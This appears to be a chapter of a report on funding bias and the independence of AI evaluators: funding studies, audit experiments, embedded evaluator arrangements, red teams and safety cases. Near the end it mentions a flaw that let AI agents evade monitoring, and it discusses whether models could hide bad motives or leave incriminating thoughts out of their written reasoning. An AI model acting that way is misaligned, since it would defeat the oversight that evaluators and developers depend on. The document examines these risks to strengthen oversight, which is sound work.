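A company or campaign group can also mislead the public with research it neither paid for nor influenced. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models how this can happen. Scientists test a new treatment against an old one that succeeds half the time, and the new one is slightly better. Officials start out doubting that it is better, see results from some of the scientists and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A propagandist sees all the results and sends the officials only those that favour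 the old treatment.

When studies are small, the propagandist has many misleading results to pass on to officials. If the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, about 26% of studies will record fewer than five successes, so twenty scientists will produce about five misleading results in every round. In simulations with these numbers, the scientists became almost certain of the truth, while officials who followed few scientists became convinced of the opposite. With 1,000 patients in each study, fewer than one result in a thousand would be misleading.

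Officials were harder to deceive when they followed more of the scientists. Adding scientists to the field often made officials who followed a fixed number easier to deceive, because it gave the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. A company that ran its own studies did best by splitting its budget into many tiny studies and publishing those that favored it. Journalists who always reported one result from each side could unintentionally slow the officials' acceptance of the truth.

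The officials in the model are less suspicious than many real ones, because they treat forwarded results like any other evidence. They also count a study twice if it reaches them from both the scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern stayed the same. The model shows that selective sharing can mislead officials even when the research is honest, but not how often this happens. An AI developer could circulate only the tests its system passed, and a campaign group only those the system failed.

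### Evidence on company funding of AI research

The best-known comparison of AI companies with tobacco companies, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), uses history to argue that large technology companies fund universities for several of the reasons tobacco companies did: to look responsible, to influence universities' decisions and the questions researchers ask, and to find sympathetic academics. The comparison shows that technology companies have the means to distort research, but not that they have distorted its findings. It also fits beliefs about catastrophe poorly, because tobacco companies publicly disputed the danger of their product, while the heads of several AI companies have warned about theirs.

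Later studies measure how much research companies pay for and how widely other researchers cite it. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% of papers acknowledged company funding and 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. Of the company-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funders and 2% of those with none. Industrial selection could produce this gap, but so could companies being good at spotting talent. The data end before the boom that followed ChatGPT and probably miss some company support, since they rely on authors' acknowledgements.

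Strauss and colleagues, in a project at the Social Science Research Council, compared the subjects that companies and universities study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' covered what the researchers considered high-risk areas of everyday use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The table shows the share of each group's papers on some of these subjects, calculated from the researchers' counts.

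| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The companies paid less attention than universities to misinformation, which mostly harms people other than their customers, and more to hallucinations and coding errors, which annoy their customers. Commercial incentives could explain this difference. But universities neglected persuasion and addiction just as much, so company money can't be the only cause. The counts are also rough because they rely on keywords in titles and abstracts, which might have missed a paper about "manipulation".

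The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than the universities did (16% against 12%), which may be the more important result for beliefs about catastrophe. Much of that work was on alignment and on testing models before release, both central concerns for people who fear a catastrophe. Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of everyday harms partly on commercial incentives and partly on what they call "x-risk" ideology, meaning a preoccupation with existential risk, but their data can't separate the two. Three foundations funded their study, which recommends giving outside researchers more access to company data, so funding could have shaped its findings too.

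Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers on social media in leading journals and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Such ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support, the kind of concentration that industrial selection requires. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the money had changed researchers' interests or gone to people whose interests already suited the companies.

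Cailin O'Connor is an author of the philosophers' letter on disclosure, both of Bak-Coleman's papers and the selective-sharing model. Much of the work on industry influence therefore comes from a small group of people who already consider it a serious problem. It would be useful for sceptics to repeat these counts, but the overlap is no reason to reject them.

All this evidence is about topics, citations and ties. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI risk studies' conclusions by funder, so the effect of funding on those conclusions is unknown. The ratio of 1.27 from medicine is a poor substitute, because drug trials have more settled methods than AI research, and a favourable result is easier to define for a drug. Funding can still mislead people by influencing which topics are studied. If researchers publish ten studies of whether models help with bioweapons and none of whether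 models make users dependent, readers may assume the second danger is small even though nobody has studied it.

### Philanthropic money and findings of danger

Foundations that fund AI safety research because they fear a catastrophe could create a funding effect in the other direction. In the example of the ten teams, a foundation that paid for five more teams using the first method would raise the share of papers finding harm from 50% to 60%. It could do this in good faith, by supporting the researchers it thought were taking the problem seriously.

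Such a foundation could also affect research by the other routes. It might pay for tests designed to provoke bad behaviour but for few studies of how models behave in ordinary use. Researchers who found nothing alarming might delay writing it up because they expected no one, including the funder, to be interested.

Concentrated funding is another concern. AI companies are rivals, so one may pay for research that makes another's model look unsafe. If a few foundations with similar views provide most of the money for safety research outside companies, nobody has the same incentive to fund research that challenges those views.

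Hardly any evidence shows whether foundation funding has shaped findings about AI risk. The 2023 adversarial collaboration, which Open Philanthropy funded, did not support the idea that sceptics become worried once they study the arguments, and Rosenberg and colleagues published it anyway. But one study can't show how foundation money affects a whole field.

Foundations can also reply that they fund the researchers who are more likely to be right. Perhaps the researchers who expect trouble have examined the systems most closely, and their methods find more harm because they detect real harm that other methods miss. The ten-team example doesn't establish which method is right. If the 80% method is accurate, the foundation has improved the literature and the company has made it worse.

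### Telling bias from good judgement in AI

Researchers could adapt Oostrom's design to AI by collecting tests that compare the same two models on the same behaviour, such as lying to users, but have different funders. If a foundation's grantees report more danger only because they study more dangerous systems, the difference should disappear when everyone tests the same versions. If each developer's tests tend to show that its own model is the safer of the two, a real difference in safety can't explain both results. The comparison would have to include unpublished tests, since selective publication was important in the drug trials.

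This would still not show whether money changes researchers' conclusions or goes to people who already hold them. A funder could find out by choosing at random among proposals that its reviewers rated equally good. The funded and unfunded researchers would start with the same views on average, so a later difference in their conclusions would come from the grant. If 60% of funded projects and 50% of unfunded ones eventually reported serious danger, the funder would need about 385 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

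To learn which side is right, researchers would also have to compare findings with what happens later. Each team could predict how often a model will misbehave in its first six months of public use, and an outside group with access to the records could score the predictions. If the foundation's grantees predicted more trouble and were more accurate, the foundation had chosen better research to fund. If they predicted too much trouble and the developer's researchers too little, both funders would have reason to suspect a funding effect.

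## Independence rules for AI research and evaluation

A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can choose a friendlier evaluator next time or stop giving the critical one access, without having to dispute the findings. To prevent this, reformers propose a firewall, a rule or body that stops a funder from influencing the choice of researchers, the methods or publication.

In an AI evaluation, a firewall has to control six things:

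- who picks the evaluator
- who pays
- who grants access to models, records and staff
- who edits the report
- who can end the contract
- who may hire the evaluator next

A company can sometimes influence an evaluation by controlling only the evaluator's pay, the text of her report, or her future access. An evaluator who takes no money and writes the whole report herself may still soften it if the company decides whether she is invited back.

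### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to have their emissions audited but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned 473 plants either to this system or to a new one for two years. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

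Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest people.

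The plants responded by polluting less. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

Nobody can separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and rechecking, because every plant in the new system got all three. The three parts also probably depend on one another. Suppose a harsh report lowers an auditor's chance of being rehired by 40 percentage points, and the next contract is worth $5,000 to him. Honesty then costs him 0.4 × $5,000 = $2,000 on average. If technicians catch a false report 10% of the time, the penalty has to exceed $20,000 before honesty pays. Random assignment removes most of that cost, so a much smaller penalty is enough. But without rechecking, a randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe or invent the readings without visiting the plant.

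AI evaluation differs from these audits in two ways. Technicians could return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again, while a developer may have replaced a model by the time anyone checks the first evaluator's work. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants, which gave them a reason to clean up once auditors reported honestly. The experiment supports taking the choice of evaluator away from the company, but it doesn't show that honest reports alone would make AI developers more careful.

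### Two earlier firewalls

The Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, has studied air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have traditionally each supplied about half of its core budget. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the research, and a separate committee reviews the results and publishes a commentary on them. The sponsors can suggest topics but don't control the findings.

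The institute's best-known project began in the late 1990s, after industry critics questioned two large American studies that had linked fine particles to early deaths. The institute commissioned a new team to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings. Car makers had helped pay for the reanalysis, so critics could not easily dismiss it as the work of a regulator.

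This funding model works best when the two funders want different answers. A government that hopes to attract AI companies may want reassuring results as much as the companies do, in which case joint funding would provide little balance. Either sponsor can also threaten to withdraw. The process is also too slow for AI, because the reanalysis took about three years, and several generations of AI models would be released and replaced in that time.

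Meta's studies of the 2020 US election left more control with the company. Meta approached two academics, who chose the other outside researchers. The academics took no pay from Meta, registered their analyses in advance and had the final say over the papers, but Meta's staff handled the users' raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy in *Independence by permission* (2023). But he said the project should not be a model for later collaborations, because the academics were independent only as far as Meta allowed.

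A later dispute shows why this matters even when researchers are honest. One study compared Facebook's usual news feed with a chronological one. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its usual algorithm during the experiment, and that untrustworthy news had circulated less while those changes were in place. The comparison may therefore have made the usual feed look better than it normally was. Meta could make these changes because it controlled the system being studied, even though the academics had full control of their text.

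### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require some redactions, which Amodei had said should be narrow.

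Redactions limited the evidence METR could publish in its largest assessment so far, which came out in November. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to tell readers that they depended on missing evidence.

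These terms were much broader than the narrow redactions Amodei had proposed, perhaps because the assessment began in August, before his commitment. But his version might have produced a similar report, because it would bar Anthropic from removing findings for being unfavourable but still let it remove commercially sensitive information. Anthropic gave commercial sensitivity as its reason for removing material in a letter to a British parliamentary committee, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the missing material and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

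METR has nevertheless disagreed with a company that gave it access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. Without METR's access, readers would probably not have learned how close the estimate was to the limit.

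Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges therefore rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who answer to the state. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

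Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish. Accenture announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, so it has more to lose from damaging its relationship with the company than a nonprofit that has no other dealings with it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In mid-November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assesses its own subject and receives only the access needed for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

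METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Limiting the work to one run makes it manageable, but METR can't follow a worrying lead into another project unless OpenAI agrees.

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, which could be harmful if a report concerned a model about to be released.

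Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks, but if an employee reveals a problem that left no written trace, that problem may never appear in the report.

Goodfire looks more like a contractor. It will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

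### Proposed standards

In September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 evaluation and research organisations. The signatories say developers should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. They also want several organisations with different views inside each company, and they want evaluators to have direct contact with company boards, protection from retaliation, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Developers could request redactions only for a limited time and for listed reasons, such as security and privacy.

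Some signatories, including Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, run organisations that would do this work. They would benefit if more companies hosted evaluators, although strict conditions make hosting less attractive.

The letter gives AEF-1, the forum's standard for outside evaluations, as an example of how to write such conditions down. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators complete. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt it.

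*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), published by the research group GovAI, analyzes the choices in more detail. It sets out seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect them, what they publish, and whom they tell about serious problems. The paper recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every three months, and access equal to that of the developer's own risk staff. A developer that refused a request for information would have to give its reasons. Two of the paper's eight authors, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, also signed the forum's letter, so the two proposals are not fully independent.

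The table compares the arrangements and proposals on the six controls.

| Control | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Forum's letter and AEF-1 | GovAI's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks | Anthropic | OpenAI | Developer, which should choose several organisations | Developer, by agreement with the evaluator |
| Who pays | Donors; Anthropic gives free use of its models | Mixed: donors support METR, investors back Goodfire | No reward tied to findings, and no other major business with the developer | Much the same as the forum |
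| Who grants access | Anthropic, at close to employee level | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | Developer, at the level of its senior risk staff | Developer, which must justify refusals |
| Who edits | METR, subject to redactions | Assessors, subject to redactions and possible delays | Evaluator, subject to limited redactions | Evaluator, who also reports whether redactions matter |
| Who can end it | Anthropic | OpenAI | Developer, but without retaliating over findings | Developer, though assessment should be continuous |
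| Who may hire next | No ban apparent | No ban apparent | AEF-1's checklist covers only current jobs | Waiting periods are an option; disclosure is the minimum |

The proposals would mainly improve evaluators' access and the rules on editing their reports. They still let the developer choose its evaluator, just as Gujarat's old system let plants choose their auditors. Having a company use several evaluators helps, because four lenient organisations are harder to find than one, but the company can still replace the harshest one.

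Charnock and colleagues also warn that if each assessment is a one-off, companies may arrange them when they expect favourable results. They mention exit clauses, which would let a company block publication of an assessment while disclosing that it took place. Such clauses might persuade a nervous company to take part, but readers would see mostly favourable reports. The paper's final recommendations sensibly oppose letting developers block findings.

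### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Joe Bak-Coleman, who also led the studies of industry influence on social media research, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the evaluators are too close to the industry. He writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel about an environmental inspector funded by a charity whose donors had stakes in BP and Shell. He also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all about them would trust the assessment materially less.

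People involved in the forum replied by sending him AEF-1, which he examined in his next essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). He found that AEF-1's employment check covers only whether staff currently work for the company they are evaluating or a direct competitor, so someone who left last month or has a job offer from the company can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

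One of Bak-Coleman's examples comes from METR's November assessment. An evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR still correctly answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. The question needs changing because it doesn't cover job talks. METR went beyond the checklist's requirements by mentioning the talks in its own disclosures, which are Bak-Coleman's source.

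Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with future access. An evaluator who wants another invitation has a reason to please the company even if she takes no money and owns no shares. The forum's signatories partly anticipated this by asking for protection from retaliation. But a company that doesn't renew an agreement can say it wanted different expertise, and that would be hard to disprove. A guaranteed term of several years, or an outside body that decides who returns, would protect evaluators better.

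Another gap, according to Bak-Coleman, is that evaluators need not disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that many former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that the public has to be able to see evaluators as independent. Moving shares to a charity removes the donor's chance of personal profit, but the charity would still have more to give away if the company's value rose, so some of the conflict remains.

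### What the funding records show

Bak-Coleman built his map of these connections with extensive help from AI and asked readers to report mistakes, so his claims about money need checking. Several of the important claims hold up.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but received free tokens to use Anthropic's models. METR used them mostly to analyse data. The tokens were a benefit in kind, but METR would have had little use for them without the assessment.

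METR has an indirect link to Anthropic through donors. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's grant records list about $1.5 million for the centre in 2022, though the centre also did research unrelated to evaluations. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, according to the company's 2021 funding announcement. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's two chief executives, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR has also had large funding from elsewhere. In 2024, after becoming a separate organisation, it announced about $17 million in support through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme run by TED.

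Goodfire's tie to a developer is more direct. Its April 2025 funding announcement lists Anthropic as an investor, and Goodfire now assesses Anthropic's rival OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but its ban on control by the company under evaluation doesn't cover control by a competitor. The announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Even without control, the investment could make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI, because Anthropic might welcome bad news about a rival.

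These records show that evaluators have financial and personal ties to the industry, but not that the ties changed any finding. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against the simple claim that such ties make evaluators favour the companies. Donors who fear a catastrophe could also push evaluators toward harsher findings, whatever shares those donors own. Because sponsorship is strongly associated with favourable results in medicine, evaluators should at least publish their large donors' known stakes in AI companies.

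### What strict rules would cost

A ban on everyone with ties to a frontier developer would exclude many of the people who understand its systems. Charnock and colleagues consider such a ban impractical because there are few experts. Milder rules also have drawbacks. If evaluators must wait a year before joining a developer or its competitors, fewer people may want the job. If they must move to a different company after each assessment, they lose knowledge that took months to acquire. During a pilot at Anthropic, METR found a flaw that let AI agents avoid monitoring after a change to one setting, which it said would have been very hard to spot without knowing the company's infrastructure.

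The public benefits only if an evaluator both finds a problem and reports it. Suppose a team of former employees would find a serious flaw 80% of the time but report it frankly only 60% of the time. Their chance of exposing it is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. A team with no ties to the company might find the flaw only 50% of the time but report it 95% of the time, which gives 47.5%. With these invented numbers, a strict rule against such ties would not improve the chance of exposing the flaw.

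A team that mixes people with and without ties to the developer could do better than a team of only one kind. Bak-Coleman cites a rule of two American heart associations under which panel members with a relevant tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluation team could similarly let a former employee explain how a developer's systems work while colleagues without ties decide what to conclude. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, on long assignments, staff who don't work inside the company periodically review the findings.

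Strict rules could also reduce access, since these arrangements are largely voluntary and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse them. This is a good argument for modest terms in a first pilot, but it is less persuasive now that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised employee-like access, because backing out would embarrass them. Their competitors have made weaker promises, so the strictest rules could apply only to the companies most willing to accept scrutiny.

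### Government evaluators

Governments can take some decisions about evaluation away from developers. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, so a developer can't cut its budget over a bad report. But the institute has relied on voluntary agreements to test companies' unreleased models, which leaves developers in control of access. It also draws its staff from the same small pool as developers do. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining.

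Governments also have their own interests. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its emphasis towards security. On the same day, ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services. A government may not welcome a report that a developer's models are unsafe if it hopes the developer will invest, and may accept such a report too readily if it is in a dispute with the developer.

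Legal powers can make evaluators' access to models less dependent on companies' goodwill. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. This lets the Commission, not the company, pick the evaluator, unlike any of the voluntary arrangements. An Illinois law requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but they still choose the auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessments can protect companies more than the public. Its example is a New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

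The Gujarat reform suggests a way to combine public authority with private expertise. A public body could collect a fee from every frontier developer and pay evaluators from the pooled money. It could assign evaluators at random from a list of qualified organisations, excluding any with a serious conflict of interest. Even if only three organisations qualified for an assessment, the developer could not choose among them. The public body could also appoint another team to repeat a sample of the tests on a preserved copy of the model.

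Someone outside the company would still have to rule on redactions. METR (2026) did part of this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from an earlier model. It saw the full text and assessed the company's decisions about what to remove. A cleared official with the power to overrule such decisions could also restore evidence that had no good reason to stay secret. If material had to stay secret because it could help a rival or an attacker, the official could at least confirm whether it supports the evaluator's conclusion, which neither the public nor the parliamentary committee can do now.

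## Red teams and appointed critics

An evaluator may accept a company's argument too easily if she reads only the evidence the company chose, even if the company can't dismiss her. A red team is a group assigned to find what is wrong with a plan, claim or system. In AI the term usually means people who try to make a model misbehave, but a red team can also challenge a belief, such as a developer's conclusion that its model is safe.

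The cheapest kind of appointed critic is a devil's advocate, someone in a meeting who argues against the option the others favour. An organisation can also keep a standing team of internal critics, who know its systems well but depend on it for their salaries. It can invite outside reviewers, whose freedom to criticise depends on who pays them and gives them access. Or it can offer prizes for public criticism, hoping to attract objections its staff have missed.

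### Assigned and sincere dissent

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on devil's advocacy found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* adds that past research had also found benefits from dialectical inquiry, in which the critic attacks the first plan and proposes a rival. In both cases the comparison was with expert advice that nobody challenged, so this research suggests that an appointed critic is better than none.

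A sincere critic seems to be better still. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared sincere dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate. Some groups didn't know the advocate's real opinion, some knew she agreed with the case she had to argue, and some knew she disagreed with it. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the advocates. Even an advocate who believed her case did worse, perhaps because the others knew she was playing a part and felt less need to answer her.

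Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey reached a similar conclusion in 2002 after putting 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone had privately favoured the same option, while in others one person disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers looked at whether the groups sought out information that supported their preferred option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly because it made the groups less confident.

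An article in Spirituality & Health (2018) suggests that people like devil's advocacy because they hope for the benefits of dissent without the conflict. An AI company that wants those benefits should give the role to someone who already doubts the model is safe. Being assigned the role could also protect her, since colleagues are less likely to call her disloyal for doing what her manager asked. But the company can't appoint a sincere critic if everyone who was worried has left.

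### A method for intelligence analysts

An organisation can ask analysts to criticise their own conclusions by following set steps, rather than appoint a critic. Intelligence agencies teach one such method, the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is supposed to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks.

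Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested the analysis of competing hypotheses in 2019 by randomly assigning 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on the same problem. The analysts who had learned the method didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. This was a small study of one problem, but it is a reason to test such methods before requiring AI companies to use them. The method also leaves the analyst to decide which evidence to list and whether it fits each hypothesis, and someone who wants a model to be safe can make both choices to favour that conclusion.

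### Team B

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, approved three panels of outside critics, known together as Team B, to challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet military strength. The critics had some grounds for suspicion, because the agency had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s. The historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, on Soviet intentions. Its members acknowledged in their report that officials had picked them because they took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the CIA's analysts did.

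Team B predicted that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. Team B also found no sign of a working Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, yet suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway. By that reasoning, both finding such a system and failing to find one could count as evidence of the threat.

The main official estimate that year was gloomier than earlier ones, although people still dispute how much of the change was due to Team B. In 1989 a CIA review concluded that the estimates made since 1974 had exaggerated how fast Soviet nuclear forces would modernise. Team B had therefore been pushing official opinion further in the direction of its existing error.

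A critic's verdict is informative only if it depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that an estimate is seriously wrong. If a critic objects to 95% of wrong estimates and 90% of sound ones, her objection should raise the official's probability only to

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90) = 31%.

If an official thinks an estimate has a 30% chance of being wrong, an objection from a critic who objects to 80% of wrong estimates and 20% of sound ones would raise that chance to 63%. A critic who objects about equally often to wrong and sound estimates may still have a good argument, but the official has to judge it himself, because he learns almost nothing from the fact that she objected.

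The same problem could arise if an AI company chose only well-known pessimists to criticise its safety claims, or if a government chose only people who had ridiculed the danger. Recruiting critics from both camps would help, as would asking each critic for forecasts that someone can score later. A joint study by opponents goes further, because both sides have to agree on the test.

### The Nimrod and the case against safety

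In some industries, companies have to write a safety case before operating a dangerous system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The format encourages one-sided evidence because the author starts with the conclusion and looks for facts to support it. The author also usually works for someone who needs the conclusion to be true.

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The defence company BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. In the Nimrod Review, published in 2009, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found the document full of errors and thought that a careful one would have caught the design flaws behind the fire. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because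 it had been flying for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

BAE Systems presented the work as finished when about 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% were unclassified. The ministry had also hired QinetiQ, another defence company, as an independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved the work without checking it properly. An outside reviewer who expects a system to be safe can therefore make a bad safety case more persuasive by approving it.

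One remedy is to require a counter-case, in which someone other than the author makes the strongest argument that the system is unsafe. If a developer argues that its model can't hide bad intentions, the counter-case would describe how the model might be hiding them and what the developer would see if it were. The developer then has to respond to each point, and whoever decides on the release reads both documents. On the Nimrod, a critic with this task would have had good reason to ask about the open hazards.

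A counter-case is still assigned dissent, so Nemeth's experiment suggests giving the task to someone with real doubts. There seems to be no good experimental evidence that counter-cases prevent accidents. But they do address a weakness of safety cases, which is that nobody has to look for evidence the author left out.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has had its own risk reports criticised from inside and outside the company. Its 2025 report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in ways that led to catastrophe included reviews by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and the outside evaluator METR (Anthropic, 2025). The staff who wrote the report largely agreed with both reviews and published it without settling the remaining disputes.

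The internal team can see more than most outsiders. Anthropic removed passages from a later report but still let the team and other technical staff read them. But the team's members are employees, so they may share their colleagues' hopes for the company and its models. Publishing the team's review beside METR's helps readers check for any resulting bias, because they can look for problems that only METR raised.

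METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It disagreed mainly about whether the model could act on bad motives without revealing them. Anthropic argued that the model would have to work out any plan in its written reasoning, where people could see it. METR replied that a model might learn in training to hide such motives as a habit, without needing to reason about it.

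METR's questions also uncovered a mistake. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on how the model wrote out its reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. To check the company's answers, METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

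An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of these before publication, and the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. The review improved the report's argument but didn't change its conclusion. Anthropic described the report as a pilot that its safety policy did not yet depend on, so the review could not have changed a decision.

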